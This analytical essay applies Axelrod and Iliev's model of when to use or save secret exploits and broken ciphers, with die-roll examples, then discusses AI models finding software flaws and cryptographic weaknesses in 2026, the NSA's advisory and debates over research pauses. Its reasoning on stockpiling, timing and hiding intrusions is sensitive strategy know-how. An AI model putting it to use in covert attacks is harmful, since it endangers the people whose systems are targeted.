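V = Pr(s ≥ T) × E[s | s ≥ T] ÷ [1 − wP + Pr(s ≥ T) × w(P − S)]

Axelrod and Iliev find the best threshold by calculating V for each possible T. A quicker way to get the same answer is to compare the value of using the secret now, s + wSV, with the value of waiting, wPV. The owner should use the secret when s is greater than w(P − S)V, where P − S is the extra risk from using it and V is what the owner stands to lose.

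### A cipher and an exploit compared

Suppose the roll of a die sets the stakes each year, so they average 3.5. A codebreaker who only listens adds no risk by reading a message, so S and P are equal. If both are 0.95, the codebreaker should read everything, and the broken cipher is worth 3.5 ÷ (1 − 0.9 × 0.95), or 24.1.

An exploit that few other people are likely to find might have a persistence of 0.95 but only a 0.5 chance of surviving a year in which its owner uses it. Using it every year makes it worth 6.4. Using it only on a roll of three or more makes it worth 7.2, and using it only on a six makes it worth 4.7. The shortcut gives the same threshold. 0.9 × 0.45 × 7.2 is about 2.9, so a roll of three is just worth the risk.

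The table gives more cases, with invented values of P and S. The last column shows the average number of years the secret works if the owner follows the best policy.

| Secret | P | S | Best policy | Value | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cipher, reading leaves no trace | 0.95 | 0.95 | Use every year | 24.1 | 20 |
| Cipher, acted on with good cover stories | 0.95 | 0.90 | Use every year | 18.4 | 10 |
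| Cipher, acted on openly | 0.95 | 0.70 | Wait for a 3 | 10.2 | 4.6 |
| Exploit that few others will find | 0.95 | 0.50 | Wait for a 3 | 7.2 | 2.9 |
| Exploit that rivals will soon find | 0.60 | 0.50 | Use every year | 6.4 | 2.0 |
| The same exploit, with lower stealth | 0.60 | 0.32 | Wait for a 2 | 5.0 | 1.6 |

The first row overstates the stealth of codebreaking, because a decrypted message is valuable only if it changes what a government does. Some actions are invisible, such as holding out in a negotiation after reading the other side's final offer. Others, such as sinking a ship, are visible, so acting on decrypted messages has lower stealth than reading them.

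A government that can only act openly will sometimes have to ignore the messages it decodes. The writer Anthony Cave Brown claimed that Britain did this in 1940 by letting German bombers hit Coventry to protect Ultra. Axelrod notes that the historians Michael Howard and David Kahn disputed the story. Cover stories make such choices less common. In the table, cover stories raise the cipher's value from 10.2 to 18.4, which helps explain why British commanders sent reconnaissance aircraft to "discover" ships they already knew about.

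### Why fast rediscovery removes the reason to wait

If an owner uses an exploit every year, its value is 3.5 ÷ (1 − wS), or 6.4 when S is 0.5. This value does not depend on the exploit's persistence, P. High persistence helps only an owner who sometimes waits, and in the example it adds less than one point.

If persistence falls to 0.6 because rivals are searching the same code, even that benefit disappears. The threshold is now 0.9 × 0.1 × 6.4, or about 0.6, and every roll of the die is higher. The owner should use the exploit at once, since they will probably lose it soon anyway.

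But keeping stealth at 0.5 is generous in this case, because people who could find an unused flaw could also find one that is in use. Using the earlier exploit cut its chance of survival from 0.95 to 0.5, or roughly by half. Applying the same proportional cut to 0.6 gives a stealth of 0.32, as in the last row of the table. The exploit is then worth about 5, and only a roll of one is too low to justify using it.

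Rediscovery changes the best policy much more when a few events matter far more than the rest, as they do in international politics. Axelrod and Iliev represent this by changing the die's payoffs to 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. With the original exploit (P = 0.95, S = 0.5), the owner should wait for a payoff of at least 16. If P falls to 0.6 and S stays at 0.5, the owner should use the exploit for any payoff of 2 or more.

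Real crises may also be years apart. An unused exploit with a persistence of 0.95 has a 77% chance of surviving a five-year wait, while one with a persistence of 0.6 has an 8% chance. Axelrod's 1979 paper argues that if a secret loses value over time even without important events, its owner has more reason to use it in peacetime.

Axelrod and Iliev warn that a country should not judge its vulnerability by the attacks it sees when the stakes are low, because a rival may be saving its exploits for a crisis. This is still good advice about flaws that are hard to find. But a rival can't expect to save a flaw in popular open-source software for long, so a year with few attacks is somewhat better evidence that the rival doesn't have many flaws of that kind saved.

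They also predicted that more searching for flaws would lower the price of exploits. At the time, the most valuable ones could reportedly sell for over $100,000. By 2024, Crowdfense was offering $5 million to $7 million for iPhone zero-days. These offers show that more searching need not make every exploit cheaper, but they don't disprove the prediction, because phones had become much harder to attack.

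### Costs that the calculation can miss

Paulson and Griffin, in *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict*, object that Axelrod and Iliev define the stakes too vaguely and leave out the harm an attacker suffers when the target finds out. Their example is the alleged American bugging of the German chancellor's phone, which damaged relations between the two countries. In their version of the model, if gains and losses stay constant, a government should use a cyber weapon either immediately or never.

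The objection about losses is partly unfair, since Axelrod and Iliev say that an attacker should subtract them from the expected gain. But their die example doesn't do this. Suppose the owner of the first exploit loses as much from exposure as it would gain from a roll of five. Using the exploit adds a 45% chance of exposure, so the average loss per use is 2.25. The owner should now wait for a four, and the exploit is worth 4.0 instead of 7.2.

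Paulson and Griffin are also right that next year's stakes depend on this year's. A government in a crisis can often expect another important decision next month, so it has more reason to save an exploit than it would if the stakes were set by independent rolls of a die. Axelrod acknowledged in 1979 that a fixed threshold may not be best when one year's situation affects the next.

The stakes should also include only what the secret adds to the owner's other options. Pesoli and colleagues cite Verizon's finding that 20% of breaches involved exploiting a flaw, 22% involved stolen or misused passwords, and 16% involved phishing (tricking people with fake messages). If a spy could get into a ministry with a stolen password, a secret exploit is worth only the extra access or safety it provides, whereas Britain had no comparable substitute for reading Enigma messages.

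### Measured and assumed inputs

Nobody can measure what a government would gain from its next intrusion, so the die is made up. There is some evidence on how long attacks stay hidden. The zero-day attacks that Bilge and Dumitras studied lasted 312 days on average. If they ended at a constant rate, 31% would last a year, so a 0.5 chance of lasting that long is optimistic for attacks of that kind. It may be too low for a careful state, because the average includes only attacks that somebody eventually found.

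The evidence for persistence is better, though the main studies predate AI models that could reliably find flaws. Axelrod and Iliev thought persistence was close to 1, because researchers had rediscovered only 3% to 5% of the flaws in Chrome and Firefox over three years. Herr and colleagues later found much higher rediscovery rates in both browsers. RAND's annual loss rate of 5.7% gives a persistence of 0.943, close to the 0.95 in the example.

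Elsewhere in the RAND study, a table by Ablon and Bogart gives less encouraging estimates for someone with a new exploit, with 79% of exploits surviving their first year and 50% surviving five years. With a persistence of 0.79, the exploit in the example is worth 6.6, and its owner should wait only for a two.

Neither RAND figure counts flaws that programmers removed by accident, although an attacker loses those too, at least against targets that update. Of the 207 flaws whose status Ablon and Bogart examined, 21 had disappeared this way. Exploit developers told them that code changes ended more of their exploits than rediscovery did. The persistence of 0.6 is an assumed value for software that many people now search for flaws with AI, and nobody has measured the true figure for a state's secret exploits.

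### How long a stock lasts

Suppose an intelligence service has 1,000 flaws and loses 5.7% of them each year. It will have 943 after one year and about 746 after five. Under Ablon and Bogart's survival table, it would have 790 after one year and 500 after five. The table suits a stock of newly found flaws, which are most likely to be lost in their first year. Over the next four years, the service would lose between 8% and 14% of its remaining flaws each year.

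Keeping every flaw secret is much harder. Even if a service has only 50 flaws, the chance that nobody else finds and publishes any of them in a year is 0.943^50, or about 5%. Anthropic has already lost flaws this way. VulnCheck found that developers had patched 18 of the flaws on Anthropic's public list before the company told them. We can't turn that count into a yearly rate without knowing how long Anthropic had held each flaw.

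The same arithmetic applies to operations. If each intrusion has a 1% chance of detection, the chance that nobody detects any of 100 intrusions is 37%, and for 500 it is less than 1%. To have a 90% chance of keeping all 500 secret, the attacker would need to cut the risk to about 1 in 4,700 per intrusion. The 1% is an assumption, because we know roughly how many attacks people detect but not how many take place.

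An attacker with those odds would still succeed undetected in about 495 of the 500 intrusions. Its rivals would almost certainly catch it a few times, but they could not tell from those cases how much it had stolen elsewhere. The advantage will probably not last long if it depends on nobody ever seeing the attacker at work, but it can last for years if it only requires that nobody knows the full extent of the attacker's activity.

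### What replenishment adds

A stock of flaws also lasts longer if its owner can replace the ones it loses. A service that holds 1,000 flaws and loses 5.7% of them a year needs 57 new ones a year to keep its stock level. If it loses 40% a year, which matches a persistence of 0.6, it needs 400, plus replacements for those it loses through use.

Ablon and Bogart's figures can be used to estimate how much work exploits took before AI. Developers took about a month to find a usable flaw and a median of 22 days to turn it into a working exploit. The labor cost roughly $30,000. At that pace, one developer could produce about seven exploits a year, so producing 57 exploits in a year would take about eight developers, and producing 400 would take about 57 developers. These estimates leave out failed searches and test equipment, so the real cost was higher.

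AI makes the search far faster. By late May 2026, Anthropic and about 50 partners had used Claude Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 serious flaws in about a month. Most of those were not working exploits, so the number isn't directly comparable to the 400 flaws a year that a state would have to replace. But a state with a similar system could probably use far fewer people to replace them.

An owner who can easily replace exploits has little reason to save them. Suppose a system that finds exploits can always supply a new one by the following year, and each replacement reduces the owner's total by as much as a roll of one adds. The owner can then use an exploit every year, gaining 3.5 on average and losing 0.45 on average to replacements (a 50% chance of needing one, times the discount of 0.9). A steady 3.05 a year is worth 30.5 today, more than the broken cipher's 24.1.

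That calculation assumes the system keeps finding usable flaws forever. Suppose instead that it has a 5% chance of stopping each year, perhaps because software makers get equally good systems and fix the flaws first, and that the owner keeps any exploit that still works. The system's value then falls to about 22, or to about 9 if the yearly chance is 50%. How long the system stays ahead of the defenders therefore matters more than how long any of its exploits lasts.

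Replenishment may also change how we interpret a rival that takes risks for modest gains. Axelrod and Iliev asked why Chinese military hackers used their exploits for everyday espionage rather than saving them. They suggested that the hackers expected the exploits to expire soon or some targets not to notice. Being able to replace exploits easily would be a third explanation. Analysts should be careful about inferring this, because an attacker using only old exploits against poorly patched targets would behave in much the same way.

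### When one scan removes many flaws

All the calculations for a stock of flaws assume that each flaw survives independently of the others. An AI scan breaks that assumption because it can lead to the removal of many flaws from the same product in one release.

When flaws tend to be lost together, years with no losses and years with heavy losses both become more likely. Suppose a service has 50 flaws. In nine years out of ten, each has a 3% chance of being lost. In the tenth, a software maker scans its code with a new model, and the chance rises to 30%. The average loss is 5.7% a year. Compared with flaws that each have an independent 5.7% chance of being lost every year, the chance of losing none in a given year rises from 5% to about 20%, and the chance of losing ten or more rises from less than 1 in 1,000 to almost 1 in 10.

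Detection can be correlated too. Suppose an attacker carries out 100 operations in ten groups of ten and uses the same tools within each group. If each operation independently has a 1% chance of being detected, the chance that all 100 stay secret is 37%. If detecting one operation also lets defenders find the other nine in its group, that chance stays the same, but the average number exposed rises from 1 to 9.6.

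*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) provides the best evidence about large AI scans. It compares companies that had Mythos Preview with Chinese technology companies that could not get it. Companies with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed. The number that attackers were known to have exploited did not change, so the scans seem to have mostly removed flaws that known attackers were not using. Flaws that a state had saved for a crisis or exploited without detection would count as unexploited, so the comparison does not measure how many flaws intelligence services lost.

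Mosk also found that the scans affected companies that did not have the model. After the launch, independent researchers who had searched only the Glasswing companies' code reported 57% fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many in other companies' code. An intelligence service with a stock of flaws in many companies' products might therefore lose some to AI and others, in different products, to the human researchers who moved there.

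A scan doesn't remove flaws all at once. By May 22, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of patches for only 97 (quoted in Openwall, 2026). An attacker that learns of a scan can expect the persistence of its whole stock of exploits to fall, so, as in the die example, it should use more of them before the patches arrive. Mosk found that the number of exploited flaws did not change, which suggests that there was no such rush in 2026, at least among attacks that people noticed.

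Over several years, the supply of flaws also depends on how quickly programmers create new ones. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (Faghani, 2026) models the undiscovered flaws in a system as a pool. New code and configuration changes add flaws, while discovery and unrelated rewrites remove them. Searching would eventually empty the pool if programmers stopped adding flaws, but as long as they keep adding them, it can only shrink the pool.

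For example, suppose programmers add 100 dangerous flaws to a product each year, and people find and fix 10% of the flaws present. The total settles at 1,000. If AI raises the share fixed to 50%, people remove 500 flaws in the first year, and the total falls to 600, then 400, then 300, and eventually settles near 200. At that point people again find about 100 a year, but a flaw lasts about two years on average instead of ten. An attacker's system would still have flaws to find, but most would be in recent code, and the attacker would have to use them quickly.

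## Test the comparison where AI breaks ciphers

Ultra depended on breaking a cipher, while the AI advantage most people have in mind depends on mistakes in software. Many of the differences follow from that. But in 2026, AI models began finding ways to weaken ciphers too. A government that kept such a discovery secret would be in a position much more like Britain's.

### The attacks on HAWK and AES

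Claude Mythos Preview developed two new attacks on cryptographic algorithms at a cost of roughly $100,000 each, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 28, 2026). Neither attack affects a system in use.

One was on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. The holder of a private key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Browsers use signatures to confirm that they have reached a bank's real website. NIST was considering adding HAWK to its post-quantum standards, and the design had survived two rounds of expert review over two years.

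HAWK relies on a lattice, a regular grid of points in hundreds of dimensions. The public key describes the grid in disguised form, and a forger has to undo the disguise. Researchers had proved that a certain kind of symmetry in the grid would make this easier, but didn't know whether an attacker could find one in HAWK's grid. Mythos Preview found one in about 60 hours of work. The person supervising it was not an expert on lattices and mostly gave advice on managing the project. One copy of the model rejected the crucial idea as infeasible before another made it work.

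The attack cut the expected work of breaking HAWK-256, the smallest version, from about 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸, a factor of 67 million. HAWK's designers had published that version as a challenge for codebreakers, not for real use. Larger versions are still impractical to attack. Doubling the key size would restore the intended security but reduce the efficiency that was HAWK's main attraction. On his blog, Cryptography Engineering, the cryptographer Matthew Green wrote that HAWK would very likely no longer become a standard.

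The other attack was on a shortened version of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), the most widely used cipher when both sides already share a key. AES-128 scrambles each block of data in ten rounds. Cryptographers often attack versions with fewer rounds to gauge the full cipher's safety margin, and Mythos Preview attacked a seven-round version.

Mythos Preview improved a "meet-in-the-middle" attack, in which the attacker builds a large table of intermediate results in advance, then looks up matches in it. At one stage, the best earlier attack had to try 256 possible values. The model found a way to fingerprint the data that gave the same result whichever value was correct, so the attacker no longer had to guess. The fingerprint takes longer to compute, but with other improvements, the whole attack became 200 to 800 times faster.

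Nobody could carry out this attack. The attacker would have to get the target to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ (about 4 × 10³¹) blocks of the attacker's choosing, and then do about 2⁸⁹ cipher operations. Green calls the attack a small increment and considers the HAWK result much more important.

Checking the AES attack also took longer than finding it. Mythos Preview found it in a week, and two Anthropic researchers then spent nearly a month gaining confidence that it was right. The HAWK attack was easier to check, because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers a key. A state searching for secret weaknesses would have the same difficulty checking any attack too slow to run, though the attacks it most wanted would be the easiest to test because it could run them.

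Green also points out that the HAWK attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics. The model applied known tools more thoroughly than people had. Such a discovery would probably be hard to keep exclusive, since a rival with a similar model can work through the same tools.

### From rumors to an official warning

In November, researchers met privately at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to discuss further work that Anthropic had shared with them, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). The work concerned the lattices behind the main post-quantum standards. Steve Weis, a security researcher at Anthropic, then published a cryptic post that added to rumors that a cipher had been broken.

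Weis had announced the Cryptography Incident Review Group, 21 cryptographers who planned to review new attacks and advise on how to disclose them. *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* (Otto, 2026) reported on November 29 that Weis said the group was independent of Anthropic and that he had not meant his post as a hint. At that point, no public evidence confirmed a practical break. One rumor was about a fast way to factor large numbers, which could have broken RSA, a widely used public-key system.

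Anthropic published the lattice results, which described an attack that would need a quantum computer far larger than anyone can build, on November 30. The same day, The Information reported that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, had told staff to stop using the company's AI on mathematics that might break cryptography. Chen warned that a breakthrough could "melt the internet," according to the passage quoted in int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026).

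On December 2, the NSA told operators of US national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, explaining that AI companies had reported "recent discoveries that impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use." *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces the announcement. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the NSA, CISA and the White House's cyber office also said recent advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat." Eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the call the same day.

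On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said the NSA's warning was unrelated to the lattice papers, although Otto had reasonably guessed that they were connected. In recent months, researchers at each company had separately found other weaknesses while testing unreleased models. These were in the underlying mathematics and had always existed. Both companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when.

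Ollie Whitehouse, chief technical officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in current use (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*). He too saw no immediate threat.

### What the companies withheld

Anthropic and OpenAI did not name the weakened algorithms, and said they would not publish their methods or the exact dates of their discoveries. They said NIST's post-quantum standards were unaffected, because those rely on different mathematics.

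Outsiders immediately tried to work out the rest. *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026) concluded from the algorithms the NSA still accepted that 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than previously thought. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was less sure, because the NSA's earlier guidance had already specified the same alternatives. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare and had been briefed, advised people to assume both RSA and elliptic curves were at risk. *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?* (Wang, 2026) cites the Financial Times for the view that RSA is unaffected. Elliptic curves are therefore the most likely candidate, but neither company has confirmed this.

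Two computers can use an elliptic curve to agree on a key over a tapped line. They start with the same public point on the curve. Each picks a secret number, adds the point to itself that many times, and sends the result. Each then does the same with the point it received, using its own secret number. Both reach the same point, which they use to make a key. An eavesdropper sees the two points they sent, but needs one of the secret numbers to get the key.

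With a well-chosen 256-bit curve, the best published method for ordinary computers takes about 2¹²⁸ steps to recover a key. An intelligence agency that could do 10¹⁵ steps a second would need about 10¹⁶ years. If a new weakness reduced the work to 2⁸⁰ steps, cryptographers would be astonished, but the agency would still need 38 years. At 2⁶⁴ steps, it would need about five hours. If it had to start again for each key, it could recover about 1,700 keys a year.

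All three cases fit the officials' statement that there is no "immediate and widespread" threat, since even in the last the agency could read only chosen targets' messages. We therefore can't tell from the announcements whether anyone can yet use these weaknesses to read real messages, even a few important ones through a slow, expensive attack.

### Schneier's case for caution

The security expert Bruce Schneier had warned on November 30 against confusing a cryptographic discovery with the ability to read messages. In *Will AI Break Cryptography This Week?* (Schneier, 2026), he accepted that a publishable result could be a bombshell for researchers, but thought it would still be far from breaking real traffic. He argued that designers expect breakthroughs and build in a safety margin. The attack on seven rounds of AES is a good example, because the full cipher has three more.

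Schneier was less confident about public-key systems. Ciphers like AES are deliberately messy, and their designers can add more rounds or longer keys. A public-key system needs a neat mathematical structure, which gives a very capable mathematician more to exploit. He expected the newer lattice systems to be easier targets than RSA, with elliptic curves in between.

He wrote this two days before the NSA's warning and had no inside knowledge. The discoveries suggest that some public-key systems have a smaller security margin than their users thought, but they don't contradict his main point. How much an attack matters depends on the system. The HAWK attack roughly halved the exponent in the number of steps needed, which left HAWK's larger versions safe in practice. The same reduction for a 256-bit curve would take an attacker from 2¹²⁸ steps to 2⁶⁴, which a wealthy state could manage, but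 nobody has said that the secret weaknesses are that severe.

### How the case resembles Ultra

A weakness in a common curve would affect many products. Wang notes that 256-bit curves were long the default in Chrome, Firefox, Signal and WhatsApp, among others. An agency could use the same mathematics against all of them, but it might still have to do a lot of work for each conversation. Bletchley Park had little work left to do for each message once it had the day's Enigma key.

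The agency could also read messages this way passively, by copying traffic from a cable and doing the calculations on its own computers.

Someone who forges signatures, unlike someone who only decrypts messages, has to act where others might notice. A spy who recovered a website's signing key would have to intercept a visitor's connection and answer in the website's place. A thief who forged signatures to steal bitcoins would have to move them on a public ledger, though the theft might look like an ordinary payment. Tsai quotes a report that four wallets, inactive since Bitcoin's first year, each moved 50 bitcoins hours after the US warning. The coins went to newer, more secure address formats, which suggests that worried owners moved them, but a correctly forged signature would look just like an owner's.

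Replacing the weakened algorithms will take years in many places. Earlier in 2026, an executive order moved the deadline for US federal agencies from 2035 to 2030. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish switching their systems in the first half of 2027.

Unlike the German navy, users of the weakened algorithms already had replacements available. The threat of quantum computers had given them a reason to switch before anyone announced these weaknesses. By 2024, Signal, iMessage and Chrome had all added a post-quantum method to their older way of agreeing on keys. When both ends used both methods, an eavesdropper who broke only the older one could not read the messages, so some organizations had unintentionally protected their new messages against these weaknesses.

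Recorded messages would stay exposed, as they do after any change of cipher, and the NSA warned that adversaries were already collecting them. If a state secretly broke the older part this year, it could read a diplomatic conversation it had recorded in 2020 as easily as a new one.

### How the case differs

Anthropic and OpenAI both found weaknesses in what they call "recent months," while the designers of DES kept differential cryptanalysis secret for about 16 years. The companies have not said how much time separated their discoveries, so we can't calculate the lead precisely.

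The companies also have not said whether they found the same weakness. If they did, one rediscovered what the other had found, and neither could have expected to keep it secret for long. If they found different ones, each might have kept its discovery secret for longer, but public cryptography would have at least two previously unreported weaknesses. Either way, both companies had models that could find such weaknesses, so a government that relied on only one company would not have had a lasting lead in searching for them.

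The finders also behaved very differently from Bletchley Park. They told the government, and the government warned the public, though the methods are still secret. Anthropic has been in a "holding pattern" on AI cryptography research since October, according to a source cited by Reuters (Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, 2026). If it stopped because of its discovery, the public did not learn of the weakness for at least a month, and perhaps two.

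Even a vague warning helps rivals, because they learn that a search is worth the effort. Valsorda published his guess about elliptic curves on the day of the NSA's announcement. But a vague warning reveals less than a software patch, because a mathematician who knows only that some curve is weaker than expected still has to find out why.

The warning also makes a secret break less valuable to whoever holds it. In the die example, being able to read a cipher without a trace was worth 24.1. If every target replaced the cipher after three years, that would fall to 9.5. The 9.5 excludes the value of old recordings, but is still more than the 6.4 for an exploit used every year.

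### Whether a state would keep the secret

In September, AI Frontiers published an argument that the public might never learn of a broken public-key system, because intelligence agencies have tended to keep such discoveries to themselves and a government might swear an AI company to secrecy. Ultra and the rigged Crypto AG machines are good evidence for the claim about intelligence agencies.

Events in December partly fit this prediction. The government helped decide what the companies would disclose, and the methods remain secret, but the NSA did not hide that the weaknesses exist. As with the Five Eyes warning in June, silence would have endangered its own side, because American organizations use many of the same algorithms as the NSA's targets, whereas Britain did not protect its own messages with Enigma. The NSA also knew that at least two companies had found weaknesses, and it could not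 rule out that a foreign company would be next.

This case can't show how often states keep such discoveries secret, since a state that made one alone could have stayed silent. Wang speculates that the NSA had known of a weakness in elliptic curves since 2015 and warned the public only after AI models found it too. The NSA's 2015 list of approved algorithms left out the 256-bit curve it had previously allowed, but the agency might have wanted a larger safety margin. Whitehouse's statement that the discovery is new also counts against the theory, though an agency that had kept the weakness secret might not have told him.

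The next discovery might stay secret for longer. Geo News reports that the NSA is considering a rule that would give it a first look at any significant result from AI codebreaking. It may also require security clearances for sensitive cryptographic work in the AI industry. Two people told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have already paused their research at the agency's request. Reuters could not establish whether the NSA's proposals would become formal requirements. If they did, the agency could learn of a break before almost anyone else and decide what to do with it.

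OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to make these decisions. But the NSA would have conflicting interests, because it could keep a weakness open for its own spying or close it to protect American systems.

### Whether a pause would protect the public

A pause reduces the risk that somebody steals a finished attack, and the time gained could help organizations replace their ciphers. US intelligence officials fear that China could take the companies' work, according to an Axios report quoted in *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

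Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, supports caution about publishing attacks but opposes slowing the research (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). She argues that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few AI companies. If American researchers stop, their adversaries can still make similar discoveries. Goldwasser has a commercial interest in the field as co-founder of a company that sells encryption products, but her argument doesn't depend on it.

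Anthropic and OpenAI cited her point approvingly in their joint statement, even though both had reportedly paused. They also said they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. These safeguards can restrict the two companies' own customers and staff, but not a foreign company with a similarly capable model.

Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." Mowshowitz partly disagrees. He thinks the government can largely stop this kind of mathematics at American companies, but expects this to delay it by between a few months and a year or two, depending on how far behind other companies are.

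He also says that defenders who wait won't know in advance which algorithms will fail, or when, and may struggle to persuade others to replace them. General AI models will keep improving, so a rival that starts searching later may find several weaknesses quickly. One of Reuters' sources said that the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. AISI's estimate of four to seven months was for hacking, and nobody has published a comparable figure for codebreaking.

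A short pause makes sense if organizations use it to switch to post-quantum cryptography. If the pause lasts longer than the American lead, a foreign state could make the next discovery first and give no warning.
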